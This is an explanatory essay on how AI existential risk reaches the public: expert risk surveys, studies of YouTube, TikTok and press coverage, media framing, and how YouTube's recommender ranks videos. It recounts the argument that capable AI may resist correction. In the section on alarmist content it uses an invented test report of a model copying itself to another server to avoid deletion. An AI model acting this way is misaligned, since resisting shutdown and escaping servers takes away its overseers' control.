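# Public perception of AI safety: explainer videos, engagement incentives and alarmist content

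## What do people mean by AI safety content, and when is it alarmist?

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems their makers cannot control. Some of this work deals with familiar problems, such as criminals using chatbots to write malware. The most disputed part deals with existential risk, which here means the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Most people never read the research and instead learn about the subject through videos, podcasts, news stories and social media posts. Often these are explainers, which are videos or articles that explain a technical subject to a general audience.

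*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both campaigners and critics switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. The distinction matters when people estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because one that costs $100 billion is very different from one that kills everybody.

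Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the main argument for concern roughly as follows. It is hard to specify exactly what we want from a machine, and a system can follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose, as when King Midas's wish for gold left him unable to eat. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system is likely to pursue those things whatever we built it for. A system that is good at AI research could also build a better successor, which could do the same, until AI's abilities far exceed ours. When people notice a problem and try to correct it, the system may resist, and by then it may plan and persuade far better than they can. The self-improvement step was an abstraction for decades, but in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) writes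 that AI's current skill in programming, mathematics and long stretches of coherent work makes it seem plausible, and that AI companies are starting to pursue it. AI could also lead to disaster without resisting human control, if somebody used it to design a pathogen.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Other critics say the forecasts overrate existing technology and underestimate how messy the real world is. The most common objection in the media is that talk of extinction distracts the public and lawmakers from misinformation, biased software and lost privacy, and flatters companies by making their products sound all-powerful. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the investment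 boom, since the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.) Even if the distraction argument were right, it would bear only on what we should spend time discussing, not on how likely the catastrophe is.

### How far do experts disagree?

The newest survey of AI researchers made the news in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Researchers could hold this policy preference because of cyberattacks or job losses, so it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

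For probabilities, people still cite a survey from October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026) re-examined the 1,321 answers to that question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

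The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. A headline writer could therefore accurately describe the same answers as "Experts put the risk at one in twenty", "about one in six" or "half of experts say 5% or less". In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

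Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that this framing itself promoted the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that it had used four differently worded questions, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This answers a complaint about wording, but does less to address the worry that asking people about extinction at all makes them take it more seriously, or that sceptics like Dietterich drop out.

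A team at University College London avoided the framing problem by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while another 4% named the problem of aligning and controlling AI. The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can easily worry more about fraud that is happening now.

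For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts rated risks in their own areas of expertise. Assuming no new safeguards, those who rated dangerous AI capabilities gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from them by 2030. But "catastrophic" here covers anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a video that presented this as a one-in-five chance of extinction would be badly wrong. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%.

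Individual estimates of AI risk vary more than any survey average suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, is listed at 20%. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving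 systems despite safety risk*. A Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a doom loop, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

Staff who post their fears have chosen to speak up, so the average of their estimates doesn't represent expert opinion. But they work closer to the newest systems than most survey respondents do, which is a reason to listen to them. In the 2023 data, only about one researcher in twenty put the chance of doom above 70%, but there was also no consensus that the risk is negligible.

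Chatbots' answers to the question vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

### Where the public meets the subject

The long video explainer is probably the format closest to a lesson. For example, the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Written explainers, such as the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), serve the same purpose.

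Interview podcasts and filmed interviews let a researcher talk at length. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, interviewed Tao Lin of Anthropic, and the interview went viral on X in November 2026. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a part about jobs rather than extinction, in which Lin says that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and that people "should be angry at me".

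Short clips reach people who would never watch an hour of AI safety content. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks about AI mostly in terms of work and jobs, and about 70% of her audience are women. There are also documentaries, such as *The AI Doc*, whose trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views when The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote about it.

Posts by laboratory staff and news reports draw on each other. Hubinger posted his estimate on X, and CBS News then reported it under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The headline is accurate but omits the words "within the next decade".

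In the 2010s, AI safety was covered mainly in books and on a few specialist channels. Nick Bostrom's demanding book *Superintelligence* (2014) laid out the risk scenarios. On YouTube, Robert Miles explained the technical problems on the computer science channel Computerphile, and later on his own channel. Wealthy technology donors instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. This spending produced trained people for laboratories, think tanks and government, but few videos for the general public.

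ChatGPT changed the audience for AI safety content, because many people had now used the technology being discussed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. That year, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025, and safety groups began recruiting creators who already had audiences. By September 2026 TIME had published a feature on the subject, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). In October a Chinese portal carried a warning from Hinton, Bengio and 20 other scholars that an "intelligence explosion" is closer than people imagine (*AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、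 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告*, Sina, 2026).

### Alarming, alarmist, inaccurate, low-quality

People who dislike AI safety content tend to combine several distinct complaints. Content is alarming if it would frighten a reasonable viewer, and alarmist if it is more alarming than its own sources support. It is inaccurate if it states something false, and low-quality if its makers took so little care that the viewer learns almost nothing.

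Suppose a company reports, "In 12 of 100 test runs, the model tried to copy itself to another server after reading that engineers would delete it." The company adds that it ran the tests on sealed computers and cannot yet prevent the behaviour. Four creators rewrite the quoted sentence.

| Rewritten sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Facing deletion, the AI tried to copy itself to another server in 12 of 100 tests, and its makers can't yet prevent it." | Alarming, and the company's report supports every word |
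| "An AI facing deletion tried to copy itself in 12 of 100 tests, so hug your children while you can." | Alarmist: the count is right, but nothing in the report bears on anyone's children |
| "In 2 of 100 test runs, the model tried to copy itself to another server after reading that engineers would delete it." | Inaccurate, and calmer than the truth |
| "AI test news: in the tests, which tested AI, 12 of 100 had copying, and that was the AI test." | Low-quality: nothing false, nothing frightening, nothing learned |

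Alarming content is alarmist only when it goes further than its sources support, so identifying it requires comparing the content with those sources rather than judging its tone or music. People can still disagree about how much alarm is justified, because researchers' estimates of the risk range from 0% to 70%. The sources clearly support "Many AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on the scale of extinction", but "Scientists agree that AI will kill us" claims a consensus that they don't show.

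Dismissive content can fail in all the same ways. A fifth creator might cover the invented report by saying, "It was only a test, so there is nothing to worry about." The fact is right, but the reassurance goes far beyond it. A sixth could say that no AI has ever tried to copy itself, which the report contradicts. A seventh could talk vaguely about hype for ten minutes without explaining anything.

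Real examples are easy to find among respectable sources. Karanam's full title includes the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by "Our survey suggests not". Respondents gave only their biggest worry, so the survey cannot show that the 97% who did not name the existential threat are unconcerned about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That may well be true of imminent danger, but a reader would be mistaken to conclude that most experts see no danger, since half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance at 5% or more.

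## How much of what people see about AI concerns catastrophe, and how is it framed?

Existential risk makes up about 2% of the AI content that people watch on YouTube and TikTok, according to *Memes > Doom*, a 2026 study by the political economist Andy Hall. The study collected about 25,000 videos with more than 2 billion combined views. Existential risk appears in roughly 3% of news outlets' articles about AI. Both figures depend on what the researchers decided to count, and other reasonable decisions could halve the first figure or nearly double it.

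### What are the videos about?

Hall searched for videos posted in 2026 that matched keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI, then transcribed them with the speech-recognition program Whisper. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, sorted the transcripts in several passes, first discarding irrelevant videos and deciding which side each remaining video was on. A stricter pass rechecked those decisions and scored the models' confidence, and a final pass gave each video a topic from a fixed list. Hall calibrated the cut-offs against hand-audited samples. Each video counts toward the topic shares in proportion to its reach, meaning its total views.

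Hall calls the two sides "adopters" and "resisters" because many of the videos coded as positive contain no opinion about AI and just show somebody using it. Adopter content outnumbers resister content by about 3 to 1, so resister content is about a quarter of the total. Existential risk makes up 8% of that quarter, or about 2% of the total. The last column of the table gives each topic's share of the total, calculated the same way.

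| Topic | Share of its own side | Share of both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters: AI memes and effects | 43% | 32.3% |
| Adopters: career and productivity | 25% | 18.8% |
| Adopters: creative tools | 15% | 11.3% |
| Adopters: education and learning | 8% | 6.0% |
| Adopters: AI companionship | 4% | 3.0% |
| Adopters: breakthrough science | 1% | 0.8% |
| Resisters: creative theft | 22% | 5.5% |
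| Resisters: deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | 4.8% |
| Resisters: job displacement | 13% | 3.3% |
| Resisters: general hatred of AI | 13% | 3.3% |
| Resisters: existential risk | 8% | 2.0% |
| Resisters: energy and data centres | 6% | 1.5% |

The resister topics add up to 81%, so nearly a fifth of that side has no published label. Artists' opposition to AI is the largest and best organised on these platforms, with its own hashtags and coordinated requests to take AI content down. The job videos are often personal, and on TikTok they tend to concern manual and service work rather than the office jobs that AI companies warn about. Scientific breakthroughs, which the same companies put at the centre of their case for AI, get less attention than extinction.

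Many of the most popular existential-risk videos show famous researchers or summarise their views. One of Hall's examples is an interview with Geoffrey Hinton titled "Godfather of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" Other examples don't fit the existential-risk label well. In one, a TikTok user warns that AI "can be very demonic". Another is about experts who fear that Anthropic's Mythos model will get into the wrong hands, a misuse risk that needn't involve extinction. If the category includes many videos like these, even the 2% figure overstates existential risk's share.

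Studies of narrower samples also find more enthusiasm than dread. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) examines news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health care from December 2022 to December 2024. They were generally positive and became more so over time, and people on TikTok and Reddit were less likely to mention risks. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) looks at YouTube videos and finds that those about creative and entertaining uses of AI often had more views, likes and comments.

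### How solid is the 2%?

The calculation above may mix two units. Hall writes that adopter videos "outnumber" resister videos, which sounds like a count of videos, but the topic shares are measured in views. If the 3 to 1 ratio does count videos, and the average resister video got twice as many views as the average adopter video, resister videos would account for two fifths of all views and existential risk for 3.2%. If the average resister video got half as many views as the average adopter video, existential risk would account for 1.1%.

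Memes made with AI count as adopter content even when they express no view about AI, as in a clip of dancing pandas. A commenter on Hall's post objected that this confuses a video's form with its content. Without the memes, the ratio of adopters to resisters drops from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, and existential risk rises to 3% of what is left. Removing the creative-tool showcases as well brings the ratio to about 1.3 to 1 and existential risk to 3.5%. The memes are relevant to where people come across AI, but they should be left out of a measure of what people hear about it.

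The choice of keywords could matter more than either of these. Hall looked for terms tied to liking or disliking AI, so the 3 to 1 ratio partly reflects how many videos each set of terms matched. A calm explainer about how engineers test a model for dangerous abilities might match neither set, and its views would then be missing from the total.

View counts are also weak evidence of what viewers thought. Another reader pointed out that a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" (low-quality material mass-produced with generative AI to collect views) counts the same as one that people loved. This reader suspected that the 3 to 1 ratio reflects what creators have an incentive to produce rather than what the public feels. The objection applies to warnings too, since somebody who watches Hinton and finds the argument silly still adds to the view count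 for existential risk. We need opinion polls to find out what people believe.

View counts also don't measure how long people watch. Someone who swipes past a panda video after a few seconds adds one view, as does someone who watches a whole documentary. A fairer unit for this purpose is the viewer minute, one minute of video watched by one person. If people watched the average existential-risk video for five minutes and everything else for thirty seconds, existential risk would have 2% of the views but about 17% of the viewing time. Those durations are invented, but the long interviews and documentaries in this genre probably give it a larger share of viewing time than of views.

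#### Counting by channel

A critic counted 271 million views on a sample of existential-risk channels, nearly seven times the 40 million implied by Hall's figures (2 per cent of 2 billion views). The two counts may not be comparable, because a channel's total normally includes everything it has ever posted, whereas Hall counted only videos from 2026 that matched the keywords. For example, the first two videos from AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, passed 10 million and 3 million views. Hall's sample excludes the more popular one, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, because it came out in 2025, even if people were still watching it in 2026.

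A channel's total views are only a rough measure of how much people watch about existential risk, because channels also post about other things. *subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on asi risk*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, tracks channels including AI in Context, Rational Animations, AI Species and Doom Debates. Totals for these channels would count Rational Animations' cartoons about alien civilisations as existential-risk views. They would also miss the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, because SciShow is a general science channel.

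Checking the figure of 271 million views would require the list of channels and the dates. Even if the total is exactly right, we can't convert it into a share of AI video viewing without the lifetime views of all AI videos, which nobody has counted. The total suggests that existential-risk channels have a substantial audience. Hall's 2% is compatible with that, because 2% of a huge amount of content is still a lot of viewing.

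#### Counting in a different month

The share also changes over time. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on from existential risk and now used AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Six months later, Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic had drawn over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

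Earlier resignation posts reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026), which calls it nearly identical to Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma's, which warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's post therefore had at least sixteen times as many views as Leike's similar message two years earlier. X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, so its figures are only loosely comparable with YouTube's. But Hall gathered the videos before Coxon's post, and the same search in September would probably have found more about extinction.

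### What a frame is

Two videos on the same topic can leave viewers with different ideas of what is wrong and who should fix it. Communication researchers study this as framing. Most start from Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which framing means selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral meaning or its remedy. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* distinguishes framing, which concerns how people think about a subject, from agenda-setting, the theory that news coverage influences which subjects they think about at all.

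The argument over Coxon's post shows two ways of framing the same warning. Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which makes the danger to everybody the problem, the companies' behaviour the cause, and restraining them the obvious remedy. The Pentagon official who dismissed the warning as a doom loop treated the panic as the problem, which makes ignoring it the remedy. Neither frame requires a false statement, and any description of the affair has to select some facts over others.

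A frame can therefore be alarming without being alarmist. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023), a guide to common media frames, does not make this distinction. It describes a "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box" frame in which AI threatens humanity or escapes human control, and adds that the sensationalism exaggerates the dangers. By that definition, even an accurate report of the 2023 researcher survey, with its median estimate of 5%, would count as exaggeration.

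The broadest recent study of AI frames is by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They represented each word in the articles and tweets as a list of numbers, which places words used in similar contexts close together in a space. An algorithm then looked for recurring directions in that space, and the researchers named each direction after the words nearest to it.

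In the tweets, the topic labelled "Existential Risk" sits near "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalent in the newspapers, "X-risk Campaigns", has "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons" among its closest words. This suggests that newspapers often mentioned doomsday alongside campaigns against killer robots, weapons that armies would use deliberately. Readers could easily have concluded that the two concerns were the same. In general, the tweets focused relatively more on social issues, and the newspapers on components and products, such as smart home devices.

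Anthis and colleagues sort the disagreements about AI into three debates. The first is about method, or whether AI systems follow rules that people wrote or develop unplanned abilities as they grow. The second is about mind, or whether AI is a tool or something more like a colleague. The third is about morality, and mainly about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. People's positions in the first two debates probably affect their position in the third. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool that follows written rules has little reason to expect it to resist being switched off, and will see a warning about extinction as science fiction.

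The interviews also show that people find it hard to name a cause, which is one part of a frame. Some participants blamed developers for the harm AI does, many blamed the data, and others blamed whoever puts the system to use. One had sat on an AI ethics committee that broke up in a stalemate, partly because other members were frustrated that they couldn't treat the AI itself as a moral agent. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn events. All of them worked in AI and about three quarters were men, so their frames may differ considerably from those of a typical TikTok user.

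### Which risks does the press stress?

Jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination get far more coverage than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the widest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started with over 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, then narrowed these to national news outlets with a rating for political leaning. They downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the others, so the sample leans towards free news. They then used the language model GPT-4o to find articles describing effects of AI and summarise every harm it found. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

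The published percentages are shares of the 16,312 articles that mention harm. Multiplying them by 16,312/42,853, or about 38%, gives shares of all the AI articles. An article can appear in several rows.

| Risk | Share of articles that mention a harm | Share of all AI articles downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, deception, politics) | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% | 12.5% |
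| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, lost creativity) | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety (abuse material, violent content) | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

These figures are close to Hall's. Existential risk accounts for 7.2% of the articles that mention harm, compared with 8% of resister content, and for 2.8% of all the AI articles, compared with 2% of both sides' videos. Some of the match must be luck, because the two studies differ in almost everything else, including period, country and unit of measurement. Still, talk of extinction does not seem to have dominated either medium in the periods they cover.

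Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned existential risk more often than those with a left-wing bias (9.1% compared with 6.8%), but mentioned environmental risk less often (0.7% compared with 2.4%). By region, mentions of existential risk were most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and least common in Africa.

I would not put much weight on differences of two percentage points, because the model that sorted the harms made a lot of mistakes.

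On a test set of 1,060 harms, the model scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it put about one harm in seven into a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had found. Some regional samples are also tiny. For example, the finding that right-wing outlets lead the coverage of existential risk in Asia is based on 25 articles.

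*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, used a different list of risks. It covers 12,385 articles that mention harm, from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Both studies cover the same period and use the same news database, so where they agree, the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. The model did much better with the new list, scoring 0.90.

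The new list changes which risk ranks first. Socioeconomic and environmental harm leads in the United States (37.3% of articles) and South Africa (44.6%), but malicious use leads in the other four countries, including Australia (38.6%) and the United Kingdom (38.0%). In the 27-country study, "societal risks" included both economic harm and much of the deception now classed as malicious use, so the two were not ranked separately.

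On the new list, extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appears in 20.0% of the American articles. The share of American coverage of AI harm that concerns catastrophe is smaller, because the category also includes chatbots with weak guardrails. Left-wing outlets' coverage in this category was mostly about such chatbots, while right-wing outlets wrote more about AI wiping out humanity or escaping control. The evidence for this contrast is quoted examples rather than a count, though it fits the 9.1% and 6.8% in the larger study.

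Discrimination is an even clearer case of one topic with opposite frames. It appears in 36.1% of the articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones, but the outlets differ on who is harmed. Right-wing outlets complain about chatbots biased against conservatives and about Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets describe mortgage software that turns down applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

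### Is the press gloomier about AI than about other things?

News coverage in North America seems to be slightly less gloomy about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that mentioned the term but were mainly about something else. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models classified each article as positive, neutral or negative and wrote down its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it.

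North American journalists write more negative stories in general, not only about AI. North American articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. For articles about other subjects, the chance was 40.8% in North America and 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. North American coverage of AI was somewhat less negative than North American coverage of other subjects, so the regional gap doesn't by itself suggest a special fear of AI.

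North American articles were also more likely to carry a cautionary lesson about AI, by 15.1 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was. This adjusted gap is weaker evidence than the comparison with other subjects. An article about a dangerous AI system may be negative because the system is dangerous, so adjusting for negativity can remove some of the concern the researchers wanted to measure. Piper and Pearman warn that their analysis can't establish causation.

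Caution also covers much more than catastrophe. The words that distinguished North American morals included "greed", "exploitation" and "bias". The most negative coverage concerned politics, while stories about health care and finance were generally more positive. English-language papers in China or the Middle East may differ from what most people there read in their own languages.

The tone of AI coverage has changed over time, but not in the same direction everywhere. Before chatbots, newspapers wrote much more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics or regulation, according to older studies that Piper and Pearman review. A study of 30 years of The New York Times, which Anthis and colleagues cite, found growing worry about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for health care. After ChatGPT, some researchers found that coverage had become more negative, but the Chilean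 press went from concern to optimism. Most headlines are neutral. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large international study in which negative headlines outnumbered positive ones but made up only about 24% of headlines even in the richer countries of the Global North.

Allaham and colleagues, Piper and Pearman, and Anthis and colleagues collected no articles from after October 2024, so we can't learn from their studies how the press covered Coxon's resignation or whether existential risk still appears in only 3% of articles about AI.

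### Who gets quoted?

For years, news coverage of AI relied mostly on people from the industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes Canadian research which found that journalists generally treated AI as business news and that "very few critical voices" appeared in established media. Most of the research it reviews predates the boom in generative AI. Reporters who rely on companies for information tend to hear about products and investment, which may help explain why the older coverage was so positive.

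Warnings about extinction also come from a narrow set of sources. Hall found that the popular videos often feature the same few well-known figures, and the September surge began with posts by Anthropic researchers. Viewers who see the same few people in an interview, a clip of the interview and a news story about the clip may feel that they have heard many experts agree.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of AI safety campaigners, thinks that studies of the press miss much of this. Her newsletter review of ten such studies, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, also discusses the organised creators and influencers they leave out. Her complaint is fair to make of the newspaper studies, which by design contain no YouTube channels, but it applies less to Hall, whose search could pick up any creator who used the search terms.

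In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) examines the choice of speakers in one documentary, *The AI Doc*. The directors interviewed AI ethicists, enthusiasts and the heads of three leading companies as well as people who expect a catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt objects that the most frightening predictions come first, that the director rarely challenges them, and that the audience doesn't learn about the speakers' more extreme proposals. She says this gives too much authority to people "flooding the zone with AI panic".

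Hall's 2% makes it hard to believe that anyone had flooded YouTube and TikTok when the sample was taken. Her point about order and selection is stronger, because a film can include every point of view and still favour the one it opens with. But she is selective too. To show that the film's balance is false, she contrasts Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", with Eliezer Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, which would have been more relevant to readers.

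## How do YouTube and TikTok choose which videos to show?

Recommendations account for more than 70% of what people watch on YouTube, according to Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues' *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). The software behind them, called a recommender system, selects and orders the items a platform shows each user, largely by predicting how that user will respond. Neither YouTube nor TikTok publishes its whole system, but engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind described large parts of YouTube's in papers from 2025 and 2026. Outsiders know TikTok's system mainly through sock-puppet audits, in which researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to them.

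### Finding candidates among billions of videos

Suppose somebody has just watched an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, and YouTube has to choose what to suggest next. The system starts from a record of this person's behaviour, which *PLUM* (Ruining He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes as covering roughly the last 100 videos. For each video, the record includes the channel, how many minutes the person watched, what share of the video that was and how long ago they watched it. The system adds details about the user and the current video.

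The next step, retrieval, cuts billions of videos down to a small set of candidates. Older systems gave each video an arbitrary ID and used data about who had watched it to learn a long list of numbers representing it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a 2016 paper by YouTube engineers, describes such a system. This approach is less effective for videos with few viewers because they provide little data to learn from.

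YouTube now also uses semantic IDs, which are short sequences of codes that describe a video's content, from the general to the specific. In an example from *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), all jazz videos share the beginning of their code and differ in the later parts. Software derives the codes from features such as a video's text, pictures and sound. During training, it also gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together, so the codes partly reflect who watches a video as well as what it is about.

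Ruining He and colleagues trained one of Google's Gemini language models on watch histories written in these codes. The model predicts the code of the next video in a history, just as a language model usually predicts the next word in a text. The system then looks up the video with that code. More than 95% of the codes the model generates belong to real videos. The model learns from clicks that engineers select using signs of engagement and satisfaction, so a click that the viewer regretted should count for less.

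This seems to help less popular videos. With the older type of model, a fairly small set of videos made up 95% of the recommendations. With the new model, that share was spread across 2.6 times as many long videos and 13 times as many Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. When Li and colleagues replaced video IDs with semantic IDs in the model that ranks the homepage, click-through rates for new videos rose by 0.6% to 1.1%. A new explainer about AI safety can therefore reach people who watch similar videos before it has much of an audience. A new alarmist video probably can too, since none of the inputs these papers list measures accuracy.

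### Putting the candidates in order

A ranking model scores the remaining candidates. YouTube's 2019 paper *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* described a model that predicted several kinds of viewer response at once, and the difficulty has always been combining those predictions. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives long-term satisfaction as the goal for the page where people watch videos. Satisfaction takes days or weeks to measure, so the engineers train the model on a substitute score built from signals that arrive sooner. They have about 100 signals and combinations to choose from, including watch time, survey answers and whether people come back.

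The published formula for this score doesn't name its factors, so outsiders such as creators and critics can't work out how many minutes of watching are worth one good survey answer. AI agents now do much of the work of revising the formula. They search user data for patterns, write changes to the code and run tests on live traffic, while human engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. One of these changes added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site and raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%.

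On its own, watch time is a poor measure of enjoyment. People may keep watching because they like a video or because they have stopped paying attention, and long videos collect more minutes than short ones regardless of quality. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer et al., 2026) describes how YouTube Shorts tries to correct for these problems. Its model estimates how much of a user's response was predictable from the video's length, the user's habits and the viewing session. It then separates the rest into how much the person watched, how actively they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative.

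The ranking score leaves out how actively people responded, because people can respond strongly to a video without liking it. A common complaint is that platforms reward outrage, and a system that counted every comment as a success would do so, because furious comments would help promote a video. In the Shorts model, a furious response could lower the video's score instead.

In a 14-day test on real users, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. But it predicts dislikes very poorly, scoring 0.0054 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.0038 for the previous model. Dislikes are rare, which gives the system few examples to learn from. As a result, viewers who hate a video but scroll on without clicking dislike may be hard to distinguish from those who were merely bored.

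### A worked example

Suppose YouTube shows the titles and thumbnails of two videos about AI risk 1,000 times each, with each showing counted as one impression. Video A has a click-through rate of 10% and an average watch time of 4 minutes. Video B has a click-through rate of 4% and an average watch time of 9 minutes. Surveys suggest that B's viewers are more satisfied, so A gets a satisfaction weight of 0.6 and B gets 0.9.

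| What the system ranks by | Video A | Video B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 | A |
| Minutes watched | 100 × 4 = 400 | 40 × 9 = 360 | A |
| Minutes × satisfaction | 400 × 0.6 = 240 | 360 × 0.9 = 324 | B |

The numbers are invented and YouTube's real formula is more complicated, but the example shows that the choice of goal can change which video wins. B wins whenever its weight is more than about 1.11 times A's (400 divided by 360), so a modest difference in satisfaction would be enough here.

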